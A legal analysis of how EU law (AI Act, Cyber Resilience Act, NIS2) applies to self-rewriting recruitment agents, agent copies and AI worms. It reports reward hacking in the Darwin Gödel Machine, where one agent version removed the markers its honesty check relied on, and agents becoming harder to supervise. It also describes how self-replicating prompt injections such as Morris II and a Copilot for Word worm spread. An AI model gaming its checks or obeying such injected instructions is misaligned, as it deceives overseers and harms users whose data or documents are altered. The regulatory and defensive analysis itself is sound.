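*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by editing its own program. It starts with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an earlier version of the agent from an archive. A language model studies tasks that this version failed and proposes a change, which the agent makes to its own code. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it still works.

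After 80 rounds, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying model's weights stayed the same, and the gains came from better tools and procedures, such as producing several solutions and choosing between them.

This would be harder in recruitment. Programming tasks come with tests that quickly show whether a change helped, whereas a retailer may need months to find out whether it hired well. The agent would have to improve its score on a substitute measure, such as how often recruiters accept its shortlist, and it could game that measure. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop their agent from claiming to have used tools when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that their check relied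 on.

### When a change is substantial

The provider of a high-risk system must carry out a conformity assessment before release to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this itself, without an outside body.

Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment, even if the same customer keeps using the system.

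Article 43(4) also contains an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider "pre-determined" at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. The Act does not specify whether writing lessons to a memory counts as learning. It probably does, since it can affect later decisions in the same way as retraining. Either way, changes that the provider planned are not substantial modifications under Article 3(23).

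It is hard to say how precise the plan must be. A vendor might write that the agent may make any change that improves its results, but this describes a process rather than a change, and Annex IV requires a "detailed description" of pre-determined changes. Yet a vendor cannot list every future edit. Zhang and colleagues, for example, did not know in advance which tools their agent would write.

The sensible solution is for the vendor to set limits on the agent's edits in advance, rather than plan each edit. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE, similarly says that a learning system's changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Our vendor could fix the data sources the agent may use, forbid certain kinds of tools, and cap how much the agent's shortlisting rates for different groups of applicants may change. CERRE notes that a provider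 chooses how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad plan saves work later, but the vendor has to test everything it allows.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the assessed version shortlists 30% of female applicants, and the vendor's plan allows that figure to shift by two percentage points. If each weekly rewrite lowers it by one point, no single rewrite exceeds the limit, but the total change does after three weeks. After ten weeks, the agent shortlists only 20%.

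CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, but suggests that the AI Office could require periodic checks on whether many small updates amount to a substantial modification. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series.) Such checks would be useful, but there is arguably already a legal basis for counting accumulated change. Article 3(23) refers to the *initial* conformity assessment, so the vendor should compare each version with the one it assessed rather than with the previous version.

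Testing a rewrite on old applications affects no applicant, but if the agent tests it on some of today's applicants, the vendor may already have deployed a modified system. CERRE finds it unclear whether trials of an updated version within an existing service count as development or deployment. Article 60 allows high-risk systems to be tested in real conditions, but it requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved, so a nightly experiment on applicants who don't know about it would not qualify.

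The grace period for high-risk systems already on the market lasts only until their design changes significantly, so self-modification could also end it. An agent that rewrites its own tools could lose the grace period without the vendor noticing when it happened.

### Feedback loops, logs and oversight

After a change that is not a substantial modification, the agent must still meet the high-risk requirements, several of which are directly relevant to self-modification.

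Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Suppose our agent records that the retailer rarely hires former warehouse workers, and ranks them lower. The retailer then hires even fewer of them, and the agent stores this as further support for the low ranking. The vendor has to design the agent to keep this risk as low as possible.

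Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, object that for systems that change after release the Act concentrates almost exclusively on this one kind of failure. An agent might instead learn that recruiters accept more of its shortlists when it gives them less detail. No biased output has returned as input, but the agent has become harder to supervise. Other requirements may cover this case, including those on transparency and human oversight, so the narrow wording of Article 15(4) does not leave it wholly unregulated. (Article 15(5) separately covers deliberate attacks, such as planting false data.)

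Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, including those that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. If our agent logged only applicants and their scores, the log would not show which version of the agent produced each score. The log also needs to include every change to the agent's instructions, tools and memory.

Nannini and colleagues propose a minimum standard for agents that change after release. The provider would take regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with that of the assessed version, set thresholds that trigger a review, and have a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial. They argue that without snapshots it can replay, a provider cannot tell real drift from the ordinary randomness of a language model. The missing markers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment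 show why the agent must also be unable to edit the log or the thresholds.

The same goes for limits on what the agent may do. Nannini and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that rewrites its own instructions could also delete that one. If the agent should not read employees' attendance records, the retailer's systems have to refuse it access.

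Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, override its output and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for agents. An automatic emergency stop works only if somebody has anticipated the event that should trigger it, and a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to.

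Their doubts apply only partly to the recruitment agent. The vendor can restore last Friday's instructions and memory if it kept copies, but it cannot take back a rejection email that an applicant has read. Nannini and colleagues conclude that reviewing irreversible actions afterwards is not enough where the remaining risk would be unacceptable. The retailer could let the agent rank applicants freely but require a recruiter to approve rejections. The agent could continue with other applications while a rejection awaits approval.

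Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures, and to assign oversight to competent people. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act requires providers to design oversight measures without clearly requiring deployers to put them into practice, which is somewhat overstated. But if the vendor writes vague instructions, the retailer has little to follow.

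Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the system throughout its life by collecting and analysing data on its performance. The retailer must also monitor the agent and inform the vendor where relevant. Monitoring mostly shows whether a conventional system works as well as expected, but it also lets the vendor of a self-changing agent find out how the agent has changed.

### Who owes the new assessment

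Under Article 25(1)(b), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider if the system remains high-risk. That party takes over the original provider's duties, including the new conformity assessment. The original provider must still cooperate, for example by supplying information and technical access.

Since software cannot be a provider, it matters whether the change belongs to the vendor or the retailer.

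The vendor built the nightly rewriting and sold the agent with it switched on, so the vendor is normally responsible for the resulting changes. But the retailer might connect the agent to performance reviews and tell it to assess existing staff for promotion. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which the company also adds analysis of applicants' videos, and considers it likely to be a substantial modification. A substantial modification would make the retailer the provider.

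Responsibility is harder to assign if the agent finds the performance reviews on the retailer's network and starts using them without being asked. The vendor designed an agent that looks for useful data, and the retailer left the data within its reach. The vendor probably remains the provider, because Article 25 requires a third party to *make* the modification. If the retailer failed to follow the vendor's instructions to block access to staff records, the vendor could reasonably argue that the retailer had made the modification.

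| What changes | New assessment? | Who owes it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewords its instructions and stays within tested limits | No | Nobody |
| It writes a tool for a task the vendor tested and documented | No | Nobody |
| It writes a tool that analyses applicants' videos, which the vendor never assessed | Very probably | The vendor, unless the retailer caused it |
| Its stored lessons push shortlisting rates for some groups outside the planned range | Yes, if this affects compliance | The vendor |
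| It retrains its model as planned, with results inside the limits | No | Nobody |
| It retrains its model without a plan and becomes less accurate or more biased | Yes, if this affects compliance | The vendor, or the retailer if it started the retraining |
| The retailer tells it to assess staff for promotion | Yes, because the purpose changes | The retailer |
| It starts assessing staff unasked | Probably | Probably the vendor, but this is unsettled |

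CERRE points to the Blue Guide, the Commission's non-binding handbook on product rules, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification does not affect. A vendor that discovers an unplanned change can instead restore the last assessed version, which would often be quicker than reassessment.

The vendor first has to know about the change. CERRE finds no direct duty on a third party that modifies a system to notify the original provider. The monitoring duties help the vendor learn that a customer has given an agent a new job, but only indirectly. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, so the boundaries in the table may change.

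### Forty copies of one agent

In January the retailer receives a large number of applications, and the agent starts 39 authorised copies of itself on servers the vendor has set aside for them. The Act does not specify whether the original and its copies count as one AI system or forty.

If the copies are identical, they are better treated as one system running in forty instances. A conformity assessment concerns a design, and an exact copy has the same design. Copying alone also isn't a substantial modification under Article 3(23), which requires a change to the system. The retailer remains the only deployer and uses the copies for the same purpose, so nobody has supplied a new product. Treating each copy as a new system would require a new assessment whenever a company added server capacity.

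However, the number of copies can affect compliance. Suppose that one instance ranks 200 applications a day and a recruiter spends two minutes checking each result. One person can do that in under seven hours. Forty instances would rank 8,000 applications a day, and checking them would take about 267 hours, a full day's work for about 33 people. If the vendor assessed the agent on the assumption that a recruiter checks every result, unplanned copying on this scale undermines human oversight. The copying could then be a substantial modification even though every copy is identical. The vendor can avoid this by setting a maximum number of copies and assessing the agent at that number.

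The copies may also diverge. If each keeps its own memory and rewrites its own tools, the retailer will have forty different agents within days. An applicant's chances may then depend on which agent reads the application, which is hard to reconcile with Article 15's requirement of consistent performance. Each version would have to stay within the planned limits. If one exceeded them, only that version would need a new assessment, and the vendor could shut it down instead of having it assessed.

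A shared memory would keep the copies more alike but also pass on mistakes. Nannini and colleagues cite tests of deployed agents in which one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety policies. A bad lesson about warehouse workers could spread the same way without an attacker.

Copies can also specialise. One might summarise CVs, another compare the summaries with the job description, and a third write to applicants. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification make it difficult for the vendor to argue that the first copy doesn't select anybody and is therefore not high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the guidelines extend to agentic systems that coordinate linked actions where those actions serve a high-risk purpose. This is sensible, because otherwise a provider could escape the rules by dividing one task among several copies.

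A change to one specialised copy can affect the others even if it looks harmless. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates patients' surgical risk and others use its scores to guide anaesthesia and alarms. A planned update that makes the first system more accurate can make the others perform worse, because nobody tested them on the new scores. Similarly, shorter CV summaries could change which applicants the next copy rates highest. The vendor therefore needs to test the copies together as well as individually.

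A copy that starts outside its assigned servers is unauthorised, but it has the same design, so the rule on substantial modification does not obviously apply. The vendor would more probably be breaching another duty, for instance because the retailer could not monitor or stop the copy.

### Retraining the model

So far the agent has mainly changed its instructions, tools and memory. Suppose it also retrains its underlying model, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters made by another company. A separate question is then whether the vendor becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model.

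Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original's training. The Commission expects a change that large to significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification.

If the agent retrains all the model's weights on one billion tokens of its own past work, the usual rule of thumb gives

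6 × 27 × 10^9 × 10^9 ≈ 1.6 × 10^20 operations.

If, as before, the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, that training took about 2.4 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is about 8 × 10^23, or 5,000 times what the agent used. Since the number of parameters is the same, the agent would need to train on more than a third as many tokens, or more than five trillion, to exceed that amount.

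Generating the training material also takes computation. If the agent wrote ten billion tokens and kept the best billion, this would add about 5.4 × 10^20 operations, and the total would still be more than 1,100 times too small.

If the vendor cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a third of 10^23, the general threshold for a model without systemic risk. This is about 3.3 × 10^22, roughly 200 times the computation in the agent's billion-token run. If the runs counted together, an agent that repeated the run every night would pass this lower threshold in about seven months. It would take nearly 14 years to pass a third of the computation estimated for the original model.

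The one-third rule is easy to apply, but it is a poor guide to how a system behaves. Zhang and colleagues' agent raised its score from 20% to 50% without retraining, so its changes would count as zero under the rule. Nannini and colleagues note that critics consider the threshold both too broad and too narrow, and that it does not bind the courts.

The threshold is also irrelevant to whether the recruitment agent has undergone a substantial modification. Training on a billion tokens of old hiring decisions could easily make the agent more biased. The vendor would then need a new assessment of the agent, even though the vendor had not become the provider of a model.

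### Whether the vendor may sell such an agent

Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act already covers agents like this one and keeps the worst of them off the market. They divide changes during use into three kinds. Behaviour that the provider anticipated and tested, such as choosing from a documented set of tools, is not a substantial modification. Learning that changes the model's weights may be one if the provider did not plan for it. The third kind is emergent drift, such as when an agent invents new uses for its tools or when its memory gradually changes how it works.

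A provider that cannot detect and describe such drift cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness, logging and monitoring. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent with untraceable drift cannot lawfully be placed on the EU market. They describe this as the current legal position, but the Digital Omnibus has since postponed the relevant duties, so it will apply to our vendor only when those duties take effect.

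Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the Act applies to agents but think its concepts fit them badly. In their view, the Act regulates discrete objects whose risks a provider can identify before release, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings it gets later. Their example is an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, so an assessment in one office would have been a poor guide to its performance in the other.

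The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nannini and colleagues say the deepest tension in the current framework is that product law expects separate updates, while agents change continuously. They also concede that mature methods for evaluating drift in groups of agents do not yet exist. They treat this as the provider's problem, because a provider that cannot show compliance may not sell the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues see it as a problem for regulators too, since authorities rely largely on reports from before release and can see little of what agents do afterwards.

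Nannini and colleagues have the better legal argument. The Act requires the provider to demonstrate compliance, and being unable to measure the agent's behaviour does not remove that duty. Their rule is also less drastic than it sounds, because a self-rewriting agent may be traceable. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept an archive of its versions, and an edit to code or written instructions is easier to inspect than a change to billions of weights. However, a complete record of an agent's edits does not guarantee that anyone can predict their effects.

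The practical weakness is that the vendor of a recruitment agent assesses its own compliance. If the vendor wrongly believes it can trace how the agent changes, nobody else has to check this before the sale. Enforcing the ban on untraceable agents then depends on market surveillance, and Gardhouse and colleagues' concern about what the surveillance authorities can see is hard to answer.

Their analysis also concentrates on agents that are high-risk and also run on a model with systemic risk, where the Act's requirements are strictest. They regard the duties on the model's provider as the Act's most significant response to agents that perform poorly. Our agent runs on a 27-billion-parameter model whose developer has none of those duties.

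### The same agent outside the high-risk list

Now suppose the vendor sells the same agent to the retailer's purchasing department to rank bids from shelving suppliers. It still rewrites itself every night and launches copies. But Annex III does not cover the purchase of shelving, so the agent is not high-risk.

If the agent is not high-risk, almost none of the rules described above apply. The vendor does not have to carry out a conformity assessment, keep logs, design human oversight or monitor the agent after release. The rule on "substantial modification" also has no effect, because its definition relies on comparing a change with an initial conformity assessment and the high-risk requirements. CERRE points out that systems outside the high-risk tier lack this baseline. The agent could therefore rewrite itself completely without triggering any duty under that rule.

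Some rules remain. If the agent writes directly to suppliers' employees, the vendor must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI. The Act's prohibitions on harmful manipulation apply, and data protection law covers any personal data. Nannini and colleagues think the Cyber Resilience Act can impose security duties on such agents, but not a general duty to avoid harming people. They also doubt that the EU's general product safety rules cover software sold without a physical product. In their view, no law that applies before release fills this gap.

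The agent may also move into a high-risk area by itself. Suppose it finds that individual fitters are cheaper than shelving companies and starts ranking people who offer their services. This may count as selecting people for work, which Annex III covers. Under Article 25(1)(c), a third party that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk is treated as its provider, but here nobody decided to change the purpose. CERRE considers the provision poorly suited to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

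The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) may help if the vendor markets the agent for general use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues' summary, such a system counts as high-risk unless the provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A vendor that sold the agent only for comparing bids from companies would have a better defence, at least until it learned what the agent was doing.

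Market surveillance covers AI systems in every tier after release. Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. But the authority may find no breach in the case of the purchasing agent, because hardly any of the Act's duties apply to it.

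Article 82 deals with systems that present a risk despite complying with the Act, but it covers only high-risk systems. If the recruitment agent complies with every requirement and still endangers people's rights, the authority can order the vendor to remove the danger. The authority cannot do the same under Article 82 for the purchasing agent, which is not high-risk.

The EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation may partly fill this gap, because the AI Act extends it to all AI systems the Act covers. The regulation lets authorities act against products that endanger users' health or safety, even if the products comply with the rules. Gardhouse and colleagues add that authorities can in some circumstances ask service providers to restrict access to the interfaces through which people use an AI system. Restricting access would help only against copies that depend on a remote model.

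All these powers require a risk to something the law protects. If the purchasing agent starts 500 copies that nobody asked for, and the only result is a larger bill for server time, the authority has no obvious reason to intervene.

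## Assistants and household devices as carriers

Self-replicating software often runs on products that people bought for other reasons. An email assistant can pass on a message that reproduces itself, and a cheap television box can host a worm. The AI Act requires little of either product, but the EU's security laws require more, mostly of the companies that make the products and run the networks. Those laws apply whether or not the message or worm contains any AI.

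### A message that gets itself forwarded

The best-known test of an assistant as a carrier is Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email assistant that stores incoming mail and searches it for relevant messages whenever it drafts a new one. They gave the assistant a message with instructions to repeat that message in whatever it wrote and to add private information from other emails. If the recipient had the same kind of assistant, that assistant stored the message too, and the cycle could start again without anyone opening an attachment or following a link.

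*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a test that used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated emails compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an assistant that writes 20 emails a day would infect four others a day if every recipient had a vulnerable assistant. If only one recipient in twenty had one, it would infect one every five days. The researchers deliberately ran the test only in a laboratory, with an assistant they had written themselves, so the result shows that such a worm is feasible, not that it would spread through a commercial email service.

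A filter that looks for suspicious similarities between a model's input and output caught every worm in tests, but it also flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. In a company whose assistants write 10,000 emails a day, that would mean about 150 false alarms.

Later experiments came closer to real products. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes instructions that spread from agent to agent in OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The researchers used OpenClaw's unmodified code, but ran it on their own test network.

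*Context Collapse, Part 3* (July 2026), published by the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy on his blog En Klype Salt, describes a worm in Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in his test document made Copilot halve the financial figures in a new report and copy the instructions into it. The new report could then infect other documents, even after he had removed the original. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that the attack still worked after two attempted fixes during 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. The worm would probably spread more slowly than an email worm, because it copies itself only when somebody uses Copilot to write or edit a document.

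OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that GPT-Red, its automated system for attacking its own models, had also found self-replicating instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files, but only in simulations. None of these experiments involved a worm spreading on other people's systems.

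The underlying weakness is prompt injection, in which a model treats the text it is reading as an instruction. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). It has since claimed six times fewer failures for GPT-5.6 Sol on its hardest test of direct prompt injection. This is encouraging, but an email worm's instructions arrive indirectly, in material the assistant reads for its user. Måløy's attack also worked on GPT-5.6.

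### The AI Act's duty to resist attacks

Article 15(5) of the AI Act fits this weakness quite well, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and an ordinary office assistant is not one. It requires those systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An email that makes an assistant send out private data is such an attempt.

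The article would cover a recruitment agent that reads applicants' emails. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) object in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that even then, the Act lists familiar attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples but not prompt injection. They are right about what the list contains, but it isn't exhaustive. The article first sets a general duty to resist manipulation, and the list only gives measures that the provider must include where appropriate. The list also mentions "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which reasonably describes an email that a model mistakes for an order. Naming prompt injection would help providers and the people writing technical standards, but it would not help with office assistants, because the article doesn't cover them.

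### A television box without a password

The second carrier is the poorly secured household device, such as an Android TV box. Android TV boxes with no built-in security or login made up about two-thirds of the devices in the Kimwolf botnet, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *The Kimwolf Botnet is Stalking Your Local Network* (2026). Anthropic based its estimate of how an AI worm might spread on this botnet. Third-party merchants sell such boxes for $40 to $400 on sites including Amazon and Walmart. Many arrive with malware already installed, or require the buyer to install it before the box works as advertised.

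The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Android Botnet Infects Over 2 Million Devices* (2026) reports that the operators make money by selling access to device owners' internet connections, getting paid for installing apps, and renting out the botnet for attacks that overload websites. An owner may notice nothing except a slow connection. Nobody has reported that Kimwolf uses AI.

Such botnets last a long time. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that the authorities seized Kimwolf's infrastructure in March 2026 and that an arrest followed in May, but that a new version had been running since February. The new version keeps its address book on the Ethereum blockchain, which has no central operator that the police could order to delete the entries. New variants of Mirai, which hijacked household devices in 2016, are still appearing after its source code became public. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet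 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) describes one of them.

### What manufacturers must do

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the law that best fits both carriers. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware or software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. The TV box is clearly such a product, but the worm is not, because nobody supplies it commercially.

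An assistant is covered if it comes as software that people install. Remote processing is part of the product if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer designed it or is responsible for it. Word with Copilot very probably meets this test. A service that people use only through a browser usually isn't a product under the Act. If a small company sells an assistant that queries another company's model, the model may be outside the product, even though injected instructions take effect there. The small company still has to consider the danger from such instructions in its risk assessment.

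Every manufacturer must carry out such an assessment and meet the essential requirements in Annex I. Five of them matter most for worms:

| Requirement | Effect on a worm in TV boxes | Effect on a worm in assistants |
|---|---|---|
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities at sale | Rules out boxes with malware or open access | Hard to apply, since prompt injection is a known weakness of the whole technology |
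| Secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access | Stops strangers from installing software | Can limit what the assistant may read and send |
| Security updates, automatic by default where applicable | Closes a weakness on many devices at once | Lets the manufacturer add filters or replace the model |
| Protection of data and programs against unauthorised changes | Makes it harder to replace the box's software | Covers attacks such as the one that halved the figures in a report |
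| As little disruption as possible to other devices and networks | Limits attacks that overload websites | Of little use against text that spreads quietly |

Read literally, the first requirement might keep every assistant that reads and sends email off the market. Annex I softens this by basing its requirements on the manufacturer's risk assessment and applying them "where applicable". A sensible regulator would accept that some injected instructions will get through, and would ask how much damage they can do.

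The most effective measure is to let an assistant that summarises email read messages but not send or delete them, as Nannini and colleagues recommend. Such an assistant could still write a misleading summary, but it could not forward a worm. They also mention the Spanish data protection authority's rule of thumb that an agent should not simultaneously handle untrusted input, have access to sensitive data and act on people without human oversight. The Morris II assistant came close to doing all three.

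It isn't clear how strictly authorities will apply Annex I to assistants. Nannini and colleagues point out that European standards bodies are writing 17 product-specific standards for the Act and that none covers AI products. A company selling an assistant therefore has to assess it against general standards for conventional software.

Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people are unlikely to use the product for that long. They have to tell buyers when support will end, but nothing obliges buyers to unplug the device on that date. For the most serious breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

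The reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send fuller details. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A demonstration like Måløy's does not trigger this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a *malicious* actor has exploited the vulnerability. The duty to report may therefore begin months after a researcher has shown that a worm works.

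### Open-source software and high-risk systems

The Cyber Resilience Act generally does not cover open-source software that its developers publish without making money. Organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use have lighter duties. These "stewards" need a security policy and must cooperate with the authorities, but cannot be fined.

Volunteers who publish an agent program for free are unlikely to have a manufacturer's duties, but a company that sells a device with the same program on it is responsible for the whole product and must check the open-source parts with due care. This division is more useful against worms than the AI Act's exceptions for open-source models, because a company is responsible once the software is sold on a device. A user who downloads the program directly from the volunteers gets none of this protection.

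Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, *High-risk AI systems* (2024), connects that law to the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that is also a product with digital elements counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity demonstrates this. The provider of a recruitment agent can therefore do much of the security work once for both laws. The rule applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk duties for recruitment. It doesn't affect an ordinary email assistant, which has no duty under Article 15(5) of the AI Act, but the Cyber Resilience Act still applies directly to the assistant if it is such a product.

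### Devices already in people's homes

Most of the Cyber Resilience Act, including the essential requirements and the support period, also applies from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then are exempt from everything except the reporting duty, unless somebody substantially modifies them afterwards. A manufacturer may therefore have to report that criminals are taking over its older devices without being required by the Act to repair them.

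The cut-off applies to each unit, so a manufacturer cannot keep selling new copies of an old design under the exemption. This is stricter than the grace period for high-risk AI systems, which covers later units of the same design. But a device that enters the EU market in November 2027 may stay connected for years, and its owner will have no right to updates under the Act.

Until then, the Radio Equipment Directive partly fills the gap. Since 1 August 2025, its security requirements have applied to new wireless devices that connect to the internet. These devices must not harm the network or misuse its resources. Those that process personal data must protect it, and those that can transfer money must guard against fraud. Almost every TV box has Wi-Fi, so these rules should apply.

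Under the directive, if a device lets its user go without a password, the manufacturer cannot rely fully on the official technical standards to show that it complies, and must have an independent body assess it. But the directive sets no minimum period for updates, and it does not cover units sold before August 2025 or assistants sold as separate software.

Both laws are also hard to enforce. A box that arrives with malware on it already breaks the rules, but the manufacturer may be using a different brand name a month later. Importers and distributors have their own duties, so authorities can act against a company in Europe if one was involved. When a household orders directly from a merchant abroad, there may be no company that authorities can easily act against. Kimwolf's infections were also concentrated in countries such as Vietnam, Brazil and India, where EU product law doesn't apply,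 but a botnet there can still attack European websites.

### Who may disconnect an infected device

If manufacturers cannot secure a device, it could instead be disconnected. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets security duties for organisations in important sectors, including energy, health, banking, telecommunications and cloud computing. It mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations, but also public telecommunications providers of any size. As a directive, it takes effect through national laws, several of which were late.

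These organisations must manage the risks to their systems through measures such as access control, incident handling, backups and checks on suppliers. They must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally a final report a month later. The maximum fine for an "essential" entity, the more strictly regulated of the directive's two classes, must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A hospital that follows these rules will be harder for a worm to enter. The company behind a browser-based email assistant may also have duties as a cloud provider, even if the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to it.

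NIS2 doesn't cover households, and it doesn't expressly require providers to isolate a customer's infected TV box. If a significant threat may affect some customers, a provider must, where appropriate, tell them what they can do about it. National response teams may scan the publicly accessible systems of organisations covered by the directive, but only non-intrusively.

The EU's Open Internet Regulation of 2015 normally forbids internet providers to block traffic, but it allows blocking that is necessary to protect the network, its services or customers' equipment. The blocking must last no longer than necessary. A provider may therefore isolate an infected household, but EU law does not clearly require it to.

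Some national laws go further. In Germany, the federal cybersecurity agency BSI can order large internet providers to redirect traffic from infected devices. It did so in December 2024 against BadBox, malware that came preinstalled on up to 30,000 picture frames and media players in the country. Redirection stopped the devices from reaching the servers that controlled them. It would work less well against a worm that carried its own AI model, since such a worm would have no central switch, according to AFP's report on Anthropic's study. The provider would also have to stop the devices from contacting new victims.

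### What worked against Mirai

There is good evidence that isolation works. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) followed 220 customers of a European internet provider whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers, who could then reach only 41 approved sites and a page explaining how to remove the infection. It sent others only an email, and a control group got no message.

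Quarantine cleared 92% of the infections within 14 days. Emails made no measurable difference. But between 58% and 74% of infections also disappeared among customers who received no notice, in the control group and two other networks, probably because Mirai does not survive a restart. After quarantine, 8% of infections remained, compared with 26% to 42% without any notice, which is a large improvement but much smaller than the 92% alone suggests.

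Email may work better for other problems. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (2019) studied servers that attackers could misuse to amplify their attacks. It found that 87% of quarantined customers fixed the problem, compared with 76% of those who got only an email.

An AI worm would probably be harder to remove than Mirai. If it saved its model to the device's storage, it could survive a restart, so fewer infections would disappear by themselves. Çetin and colleagues found that Mirai's reinfection rate was only 5% in five months, although devices in their laboratory were reinfected within minutes. They could not explain the difference, so another worm's reinfection rate may not be as low.

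Finding the infections is also difficult. The feed that the provider relied on included only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers' best sensor recorded each day. Kimwolf used around 12 million internet addresses a week for some two million devices, so a provider has to match each address with the right customer at the right time. Even then, the provider usually doesn't know which device in the house is infected. Many customers in the Mirai study tried to fix the problem by running antivirus software on their computers.

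The provider also had little reason to extend quarantine to all its customers. It pays for the help desk and annoys its customers, while much of the benefit goes to websites that the botnet would otherwise attack. It did not quarantine customers of its cheaper brand, and Çetin and colleagues expect that weak incentives will keep quarantine from being used more widely. An EU duty to isolate infected devices could change this, but it would need safeguards for people who depend on their connection for work or medical equipment.

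### Whether secure carriers are enough

There is a fairly strong argument that, for household devices, a rule on AI systems that copy themselves might be unnecessary if these laws worked well. A worm needs a way in, and a password that keeps out Mirai also keeps out a worm with a language model if both rely on the same weakness. Security rules also work when the worm's author is anonymous, and nobody has to decide whether the worm is an AI system to apply them.

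A simple calculation shows how much security and clean-up could achieve together. If a worm picks its targets at random, then early in an outbreak

daily growth rate ≈ spread rate × share of devices still vulnerable − clean-up rate.

Suppose a worm's infections double every three days when every device is vulnerable, a spread rate of about 0.231 a day. If manufacturers secured three-quarters of the devices, infections would double every 12 days. If providers instead cleaned up each infection after 14 days on average, infections would double about every 4.3 days. Neither measure alone would stop the worm. With both, the growth rate would be 0.231 × 0.25 − 1/14, or about −0.014 a day, and the outbreak would shrink.

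However, this assumes that a secured device stays secure. An AI-driven worm might look for another weakness when the first no longer works, much as the agents in Palisade's experiment had to find their own way into the target. Devices also have to be secure wherever the worm spreads, which may be mostly outside the EU.

The argument is weaker for assistants, because a useful assistant has to read messages from strangers, and nobody knows how to ensure that it never follows instructions in them. Removing its ability to send email stops the worm but makes the assistant much less useful. The filter from the Morris II experiment is more promising because it detects copying rather than a particular attack. None of these laws specifically requires such a filter, though a regulator could read Annex I as requiring one where the risk is high enough.

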